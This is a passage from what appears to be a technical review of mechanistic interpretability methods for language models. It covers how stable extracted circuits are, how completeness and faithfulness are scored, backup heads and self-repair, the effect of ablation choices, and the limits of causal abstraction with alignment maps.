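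They extracted three circuits for each version from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. The extraction algorithm, ACDC, goes through a model's connections and removes each one that has little effect on the output. It removes a connection by replacing its value with the value from a prompt without the repeated sequence, whereas Chen and colleagues replace it with zero.

Circuits from different bands differed, as the table shows, but in the larger models, two circuits from the same band differed almost as much. The last column shows how specific the circuits' extra connections were to one band. To measure this, the researchers started with the connections shared by all five versions, added further connections from one band's circuit, and compared the improvement on that band with the improvement on the others.

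| Model size | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Improvement that carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits had zero accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them recurred in all three extractions, so most of them look like accidents of the search.

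In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five versions of the circuit recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections found in all five recovered only 14% of it in the largest model. This makes sense if the model has several interchangeable routes for some steps and each extraction keeps a slightly different selection of them. The connections found in all five were rich in the types of head that researchers already associate with copying, including induction heads.

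The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, at the most effective layer, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band had nearly the same success rate.

#### Could the test detect a real difference?

The researchers also checked whether the method always makes circuits look interchangeable, which would make these results uninformative. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue word that determines which one applies. One rule is to copy a word from the prompt, and the other is to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components, with copying mainly in the attention heads and the table mainly in the MLP layers.

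The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and worked equally well on each other's test data. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore separate mechanisms this distinct, but competing mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

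The researchers repeated the main comparison on a grammar task in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". Again the circuits differed, but this time 94–99% of the benefit of their extra connections carried over.

#### What "one mechanism" leaves open

The evidence comes from one family of models and two tasks, and word frequency was the main thing that varied. The transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every position in the text at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions without the test showing it. A head that appears in two circuits may also handle different features in each.

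Although the circuits are interchangeable, word frequency does affect how early the models settle on a prediction. When the researchers converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, the models settled on common words about 61–72% of the way through their layers and on rare words 78–90% of the way through.

The researchers distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may each be enough for the task, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two. The results are also consistent with the third, but establishing it would require ablating several circuits together.

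The results of Chen and colleagues fit this reading fairly well, since their 20 circuits also share a small set of connections that performs most of the task. However, the two studies use different standards for a working circuit. When the researchers replaced the missing connections with zeros, as Chen and colleagues do, the ACDC circuits for the copying task fell to near chance in models of 410 million parameters or more. Those circuits show which connections need to carry information about the repeated sequence, but they still rely on ordinary activity elsewhere in the model.

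### Keeping whole components can inflate accuracy

A circuit's accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps single connections or whole components. Suppose a circuit includes head H's connection to an MLP layer but not H's connection to head K. A *connection-level* test sends H's normal output only to the MLP layer, while a *component-level* test sends it to everything that normally receives it, including K.

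In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, switching to the component-level test raised the accuracy of the copying circuits' strict core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. The component-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also can't distinguish between circuits that use the same components in different ways.

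The researchers measured this effect on the core, so scores for complete circuits are probably less inflated. But many published scores were measured by keeping whole components. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept each of their 26 IOI heads whole, so their score of 87% does not show that any particular set of connections between those heads is enough to produce the behaviour.

### One circuit can combine several mechanisms

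Many circuits may describe one mechanism, but Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that one circuit can also describe several mechanisms. They took two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently: addition and *entity binding*, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. They extracted a circuit for each task and another from an equal mixture of both.

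The table shows the circuits' faithfulness. A score of 1 means a circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It shared 98% of its connections with one or both of the separate circuits, so it was a combination of them rather than a new mechanism that handles both tasks. An investigator who saw only its scores could not tell that it combined two mechanisms.

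The same thing could happen within a single task if a model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and tested whether a circuit for one variant also worked on another. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

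The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other's necessary components plus extra ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for instance, circuits for copying rare words worked better on common words than common-word circuits did on rare words, which the researchers attribute to the rare-word circuits being larger. Still, some one-way losses in Rai and colleagues' study were substantial. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

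*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also summarises work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. The circuits formed families that depended on the prompt's template. A Name Mover Head could keep its general role across templates but carry different signals in each, so circuits with the same heads may compute the answer differently.

### Noise in the search

Some of the variation between circuits comes from measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) reports that a component's effect varies greatly from one input to another, even when researchers measure it exactly. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, which adds error. Researchers then choose the circuit by averaging the results over a dataset, and small changes to the data or settings can produce a very different one.

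An average over prompts can be a poor description of what a component does. If ablating a head lowers the right answer's logit by 8 on one prompt and raises it by 2 on another, the average reduction is 3, which describes neither case. If the cutoff for including a head is about 3, a slightly different sample of prompts could change whether the head is included in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues found that details unrelated to the task can change which circuit a method finds. ACDC examines the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When the researchers shuffled this order on the IOI task, the circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. With another method, which ranks connections by their estimated effects, changing the names in the prompts also changed the circuit.

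*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends repeating each search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes. This would show whether the circuit is unstable, but not whether it varies because of noise or because the model handles some prompts differently. To look for such differences, Rai and colleagues first group prompts on which similar connections seem to matter, then extract one circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether each circuit fails on the other groups' prompts.

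## What do completeness scores measure?

Many circuits can explain the same behaviour, which would matter less if researchers could check that the one they found leaves nothing out. Several scores are called completeness, but they test different things, and a circuit can score perfectly on the most common one while omitting parts that the network uses. Attribution graphs have a separate completeness score, which measures how much of a graph depends on error terms.

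### How the IOI circuit was tested

Wang and colleagues' IOI study set three criteria for a circuit. The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness) and include no others (minimality). F(C) is the average preference for the right name when only the circuit C runs and averages replace the outputs of all other components. For the whole model M, this preference was 3.56. The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short, so its faithfulness was 87%.

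"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) shows why faithfulness is not enough with a hypothetical model that contains two identical copies of a circuit and answers correctly if either copy works. One copy alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only that copy omits half of the mechanism. Breaking the named copy reveals the omission, because the model still answers correctly when the explanation implies it should fail.

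Their completeness test generalises this idea. For any subset K of the circuit, the investigator removes K from both the circuit and the model, then compares what is left:

incompleteness at K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit is complete, this should be small for every K. I will call this the *subset test*.

A circuit of *n* parts has 2ⁿ subsets. The 26 heads have about 67 million, and a circuit of 1,000 connections has more than 10³⁰⁰. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only some subsets, which they chose in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search that added one component at a time to K to make the difference as large as possible.

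The random subsets and the whole classes gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's preference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). The circuit therefore failed the test. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes with no obvious pattern, which made it hard to learn what was missing.

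Testing random subsets can easily miss an omission. Suppose a model gives the right answer if any one of 21 interchangeable heads is working, and a circuit includes 20 of them. The circuit and the model differ only when the removed subset K contains all 20, which happens for about one random subset in a million.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its preference for the right name was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

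A head passes the minimality test if there is some subset K of the circuit's other heads such that, once K is removed, removing the head as well changes the circuit's performance. All 26 heads passed, although removing some of them changed performance by only about 1% of the full model's preference. Under this test, backup heads count as necessary because they matter once the Name Mover Heads are removed.

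### Backup heads and self-repair

*Self-repair* means that other components compensate for an ablated one, as the backup heads did for the Name Mover Heads. Of the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit, four behave much like Name Mover Heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy the wrong name before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

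*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that backup heads explain only part of the self-repair in this task. Two *negative heads*, which lower the score of names they attend to, accounted for 39% of it. These heads normally attend to the correct name and lower its score, but when the Name Mover Heads are removed, they attend to it less and so lower its score less. A model can therefore partly make up for a lost component without using a backup, because removing the component can also weaken the heads that counteract it.

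Self-repair also occurs outside this task and in models other than GPT-2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and ran similar tests on models of other sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablating them usually still had a small effect.

Whether an explanation should include a backup depends on what the explanation is for. A backup that does nothing until another head is ablated is not part of how the intact model answers, but an explanation that omits it will give wrong predictions about that ablation. The subset test compares damaged circuits with damaged models, so a circuit must include backups to pass.

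### A cheaper score

Most recent studies replace the subset test with a single measurement. They ablate the whole circuit, leave the rest of the network running, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as follows, where *m* is a measure of performance and ∅ is the network with every candidate component ablated:

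completeness = (*m*(M without C) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

A perfect score is 0, which means the network does no better without the circuit than with everything ablated. I will call this the *complement score* because it tests everything outside the circuit. The corresponding faithfulness score replaces *m*(M without C) with *m*(C), and its perfect value is 1.

These two scores cover only two of the 2ⁿ subsets K in the subset test. When K is empty, the test compares the circuit with the full model, which is faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, it compares an empty circuit with the model minus the circuit, which is the complement score before normalisation.

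Three small networks show what this can miss. Every part is active unless ablated, which sets it to 0, and each network outputs 1 if its rule is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Each full network outputs 1, and each outputs 0 with every part ablated, so the last two columns are also the circuit's faithfulness and complement scores.

| Network's rule | Proposed circuit | Circuit alone (ideal: 1) | Network without the circuit (ideal: 0) |
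|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | A₁ | 1 | 1 |
| A₁ and A₂ | A₁ | 0 | 0 |
| At least two of A₁, A₂ and A₃ | A₁ and A₂ | 1 | 0 |

In the "or" network, A₁ is perfectly faithful, but its poor complement score reveals that the circuit is missing A₂, which keeps the output at 1 when A₁ is removed. In the "and" network, A₁ gets a perfect complement score even though it can't produce the behaviour alone. A good complement score therefore shows that the network needs the circuit to produce the behaviour, but not that the circuit is complete, because removing a single essential part can be enough to stop the behaviour.

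In the last network, any two of A₁, A₂ and A₃ pass both tests. An investigator who found one of these pairs would have perfect scores and no hint that a third part exists. The subset test reveals the missing part. If the circuit is A₁ and A₂, and we remove A₁ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has only A₂ left and outputs 0, but the network still has A₂ and A₃ and outputs 1.

The number of tied circuits grows quickly with the size of the network. If the rule is "at least 11 of 21 parts", any 11 parts pass both tests, so 352,716 circuits tie. Real networks may not contain rules this tidy, but the low-overlap IOI circuits in the previous section also passed both kinds of test.

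Arora and colleagues report nearly perfect faithfulness and complement scores for circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". These scores are good evidence that a small set of neurons controls the choice, but they don't rule out a situation like the two-of-three network. They also don't show which attention heads the circuit relies on, because the candidates were MLP neurons.

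### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The "or" and "and" cases also explain why search methods leave out parts of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. A component needs all its inputs in an AND gate and any one of them in an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share.

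As in the Colosseum example, an investigator can remove an input's information from a normal run (*noising*) or restore it to a run that lacks it (*denoising*). Chen and colleagues built each gate in a tiny transformer with two inputs. The table shows how the output changes when we test input A₁.

| Gate | Removing A₁ from a normal run | Restoring A₁ to an empty run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
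| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 |

Removing information reveals AND and ADDER inputs but not OR inputs, while restoring it reveals OR and ADDER inputs but not AND inputs. Most circuit searches only remove information, so they handle OR gates badly. How badly depends on the method:

- ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, discards the first input to an OR gate because nothing happens, then keeps the last one because the output now depends on it. The order of the search determines which input survives.
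- Edge Pruning, which adjusts all connections together, also keeps one input. Its random starting values determine which.
- Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients keep neither input, because they score each one with the other still in place.

Optimising for faithfulness with as few connections as possible makes this worse. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit with a perfect complement score instead contains every OR input but only one input to each AND gate.

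#### Combining removal and restoration

Chen and colleagues propose running every search in both directions, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. They classify connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The two searches have to return similar numbers of connections, because otherwise many ADDER connections appear in only one list and are mislabeled as AND or OR.

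They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, keeping circuits the same size. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a standard one, and the difference was largest for the gradient method. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, combining reduced the average number of connections on which two runs differed by about 90 with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with the gradient method.

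Faithfulness hardly changed, except with the gradient method, where it improved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better. But this result is what we should expect from an OR gate, since adding the second input can't make a circuit more faithful if it already works with one.

The gates were also consistent with the known IOI circuit. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

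#### A gate that both directions miss

The combined method fails on the two-of-three network if the network computes its rule in one step. Removing one part from a normal run leaves two, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one part to an empty run leaves the network one short of the two it needs, so the output stays at 0. A method that scores each part separately will therefore find no effect in either direction.

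ACDC gives the wrong answer. It discards A₁ and keeps A₂ and A₃ when it removes information, and does the same when it restores information in the same order. Because both searches find the same two connections, the combined method would label them as an ADDER gate and leave out A₁.

#### Removing the main parts first

To find A₁, the investigator has to test combinations of parts. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a way to do this without trying every subset. The investigator chooses a set S of components already known to matter, then measures how much more important every other component becomes when S is gone:

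score of *u* = (effect of ablating *u* after removing S) − (effect of ablating *u* with S in place)

In the two-of-three network, ablating A₁ alone does not change the output. If S is A₂, ablating A₁ after removing S changes the output from 1 to 0, so A₁ gets a high score.

Gong and colleagues prove that this extra step is sometimes necessary. A backup that is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never does anything, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish the two.

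They tested the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three Name Mover Heads and ranking the remaining 141 heads. The ranking scored 0.941, where 1 means all eight known backup heads are at the top and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the ranking averaged only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on disrupting the model.

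Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete IOI circuit only reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also depends on the investigator's choice of S, so it can find backups for a part already identified but may miss a redundant group that nobody has noticed.

### Scores depend on the ablation

For all these scores, the investigator must choose what replaces the ablated components' outputs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much this choice matters by rescoring the IOI circuit in different ways.

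Ablating connections gave much higher faithfulness scores than ablating whole heads. Inserting values from another prompt gave lower scores than inserting averages. Ablating heads at every word also gave lower scores than ablating them only at the positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed kept only the circuit's connections at the specified positions, and its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues might have chosen a different circuit if they had seen these scores.

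The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave substantially lower scores than the second for the IOI circuit. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

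#### The ablation helps define the task

Measurement error doesn't explain all of these differences. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose mechanism was known because software had compiled it from a short program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Setting this connection's value to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another input of the same length changes nothing.

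Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. Earlier tests had used different ablations for these two steps, and the resulting mismatch was wrongly counted as a failure of the search methods.

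Likewise, for IOI, zero ablation is better if the investigator wants to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model picks between names.

#### A recent example

The choice of ablation matters in larger models too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B learns a labelling rule from its prompt. The model sees a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and has to label a new sentence. At the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside their circuit. The test therefore doesn't cover how the model processes the earlier examples.

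When they replaced the heads outside their 67-head circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. These averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the model stopped working whichever heads they kept. When they instead used values from similar prompts with the same pair of labels, the test could distinguish between the circuits. In their first version, they mistakenly mixed prompts with different labels, which changed some results by almost as much as the whole effect.

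The table shows the results with values from matched prompts, for a slightly larger circuit of 79 heads and a final version with 189 heads. Each number is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, calculated by adding the reported change to the intact model's value.

| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol-like labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.55 | 1.14 |
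| 79 heads in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 heads in the circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the intact model's margin, but these figures give 49% for one kind of label and 59% for the other. The 189-head circuit's margin is more than twice the intact model's.

#### What a score above 100% means

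A faithfulness above 100% means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the investigator leaves out components that lower the right answer's score. Suppose some heads add 5 to that score and others subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the heads that add to the score has a faithfulness of 5 ÷ 3, or 167%.

Without the helpful heads, the model has a score of −2, so the complement score is −2 ÷ 3, or −67%. When parts simply add up like this, the two scores always sum to 100%, so the complement score adds no information.

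In the Qwen3-4B study, many of the omitted heads in the last layers act as "brakes" that lower the score of the most recent label. Gao and Gao found that removing these heads increased the margin, and they consider their circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable if a complete circuit only has to include everything needed to produce the answer. But the circuit more than doubles the margin, so it is incomplete if it must include everything that affects the answer.

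One solution is to penalise a circuit for overshooting. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, searched for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single exam question and found that ordinary faithfulness scores often went above 1 or below 0. They propose this score instead, where *m*(M′) is the full model's performance on a corrupted version of the question:

1 − |*m*(M) − *m*(C)| ÷ |*m*(M) − *m*(M′)|, or 0 if this is negative

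For one question, the full model's performance was −0.04, and it fell to −0.16 on the corrupted version of the question. A circuit with a performance of 0.10 had an ordinary score of 2.15 but a new score of 0, because its performance was further from the full model's than −0.16 was. The 167% circuit above would have a new score of 33%. The new score treats overshooting as an error, but it can't detect when a circuit omits helpful and opposing components whose effects cancel.

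#### Starting from something other than an empty model

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) raises a different objection to testing circuits inside a full model. If the rest of the model is still running, the circuit may depend on it, so the test can't show that the circuit is sufficient. But setting everything else to zero may make even a real circuit fail, because it lacks its ordinary inputs.

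They suggest starting from a minimal network whose behaviour is already understood and adding the circuit to it. To find a candidate, they searched language models for small subnetworks that predict the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters (not counting embeddings) matched such predictions with a correlation of 0.96. They have not yet added larger circuits to it, so it is unclear whether doing so would give more consistent scores.

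### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how high other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with tests that a circuit passes or fails. They used three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as to underperform it. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
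- *Independence*: after removing the circuit, the model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the intact model does on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

Two circuits in compiled transformers, where the mechanism was known, passed all three tests. Four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models did worse.

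| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming a variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The independence test is stricter than the complement score. A model without its circuit might perform poorly on average but still do slightly better on the prompts that the intact model does well on, which would show that some relevant information remains. The equivalence test is also strict, because it measures how often the circuit does worse than the model but not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a test with too few prompts may not detect a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this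 happens.

The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But when Shi and colleagues ablated by inserting values from altered prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

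Their minimality test also conflicts with completeness. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of these connections may be irrelevant, but the test removes one connection at a time, so it would also reject a real backup. In the two-of-three network, it would classify every part of the full set as unnecessary, whereas the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues would classify every part as necessary, because each one matters once another has been removed.

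#### Stable circuits can still be incomplete

Several 2026 studies measure how much a circuit changes when the investigator makes different but reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation, the prompts, circuit size and other settings for one model and one task. The circuits it found scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. This suggests that the circuits found contain real information but depend heavily on the settings.

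*CIRCUS* (2026) uses this variation to sort connections into a core that appears under almost all settings, a contingent group that appears under some, and noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) instead tries to reduce the variation with a search method that finds more similar circuits when researchers resample the prompts. The method's circuits were about as faithful as those from an established gradient method across four models and three tasks.

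Greater stability doesn't imply greater completeness. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the gradient method's circuits varied least between seeds, but only because it consistently missed every input to an OR gate. A search that kept a different input on each run would look less stable, and *CIRCUS* would probably classify those inputs as contingent. Some connections that vary between runs may therefore be redundant parts that a complete explanation must include.

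## Does a perfect match with an algorithm show that the network runs it?

Completeness scores test which parts of a network belong in a circuit, not what those parts compute. To test claims about the computation, researchers can use causal abstraction. They match the steps of a candidate algorithm to the network's activations, then check that changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching activations. But an algorithm can pass this test perfectly even if the network doesn't run it, because the result depends on how researchers match steps to activations.

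### Swapping a step

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second pair does), and answers "true" when they are equal. Written this way, the algorithm is a small causal graph, so an investigator can intervene on its variables just as they would on a network's activations.

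An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. On the base, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false". On the source, Y₁ is false. Inserting that value into the base run makes the two variables equal, so the answer becomes "true".

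The investigator then copies the activations that supposedly represent Y₁ from the network's source run into its base run. If these activations play the role of Y₁, the network's answer should also change to "true". This is activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result of each patch.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the shapes algorithm. They used three possible shapes so they could check every case: 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources (one for each variable). The network matched the algorithm every time.

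### The alignment map

In the hand-built network, Y₁ and Y₂ each have four neurons of their own. Trained networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as a learned reversible function that exposes the variables encoded in a network's activations. The map turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, called coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates, reverse the map to get activations, and run the rest of the network.

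The spam filter from earlier shows why the map matters. The filter computes M = A and B, then flags the message if M or C is 1. Suppose it stores M and C in two neurons, as *n*₁ = M + C and *n*₂ = M − C, and flags the message if *n*₁ is above zero. Neither neuron represents M alone, but half their sum, (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/2, is M, and half their difference is C. The table compares two guesses about where M is. In each row, M is swapped from the source into the base. Inputs are in the order A, B, C.

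| Base | Source | Algorithm's output | Output after swapping *n*₁ | Output after swapping half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these four swaps, the IIA is 50% for *n*₁ and 100% for half the sum. Over all 64 combinations of base and source, swapping *n*₁ gives a match in only 40, or 62.5%, because the swap also changes C.

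#### Distributed alignment search

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the map from data. The researcher chooses a layer and how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The map is a rotation of the layer's activations, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons, like the sum in the spam filter. Training performs many interchange interventions and adjusts the rotation whenever the network's output differs from the algorithm's. The network's weights do not change. The researcher then measures IIA on new swaps.

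This training compares only the final outputs. It doesn't directly check whether the coordinates for Y₁ take one set of values when the first pair matches and another when it doesn't. It also doesn't constrain the coordinates that aren't assigned to any variable. These keep their base values during a swap and may contain anything, even a complete copy of the input.

For example, a different algorithm for the shapes task has only one intermediate variable, Y₁, and compares the second pair in its last step. A network could match this algorithm perfectly whether the layer has already compared the second pair or still stores its two shapes separately, because the match doesn't test what form that information takes in the unassigned coordinates.

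#### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is stricter about the parts that an explanation leaves out. According to Geiger and colleagues, the investigator replaces the value on every connection in the network. Connections outside the explanation receive values from random inputs, because they are not supposed to matter. Connections inside it receive values from a random input that gives the corresponding variable the same value. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform the task.

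Suppose a spam filter has a neuron for M, and a message contains a link but comes from a known sender, so M is 0. A researcher using causal scrubbing might replace the neuron's value with its value on a message with no link, where M is also 0, and predict that nothing changes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher would take the value from a message where M is 1 and predict that the filter flags the original message.

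Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. It can show that certain differences don't matter, but not that changing the neuron has the same effect as changing M. It can also pass explanations that are too detailed. If someone claims that a neuron represents the entire input, causal scrubbing can only replace the neuron's value with the same value, so the claim passes whatever the neuron does.

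### Any network can match any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which is true of text and digital images.
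- Every layer retains the input, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough for the algorithm's steps, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption that layers retain the input, even though a network could in principle discard what it no longer needs. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

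#### How the construction works

For example, we want a map under which the spam filter that computes M appears to run the rival algorithm from earlier, which computes P = A or C and Q = B or C, then Y = P and Q. We assume that one layer has different activations for each of the eight inputs, numbered 1 to 8 in the order of the earlier truth table.

1. The map gives the activations for input 1 the code (1, 1, 1), those for input 2 the code (2, 2, 2), and so on. We assign the first number to P and the second to Q, and leave the third unassigned.
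2. Each number identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of P from the first number and the value of Q from the second.
3. Now we swap P from input 5 (only A is 1) into a run on input 3 (only B is 1). This gives the code (5, 3, 3). No real input has this code, so we can choose which activations it stands for.
4. P is 1 on input 5 and Q is 1 on input 3, so the rival algorithm flags the message. We therefore choose some unused activations that make the filter flag it.

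We then do the same for the rest of the 504 mixed codes. We never run out of unused activations, because infinitely many activations of a layer lead to each output and real inputs produce only a small part of them. This gives an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that the filter doesn't run.

Earlier, setting P to 1 distinguished these two mechanisms because the investigator knew which activations were P. Here, the map determines what setting P to 1 does to the network, and we chose the map to give the right answers.

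### Matching networks that cannot do the task

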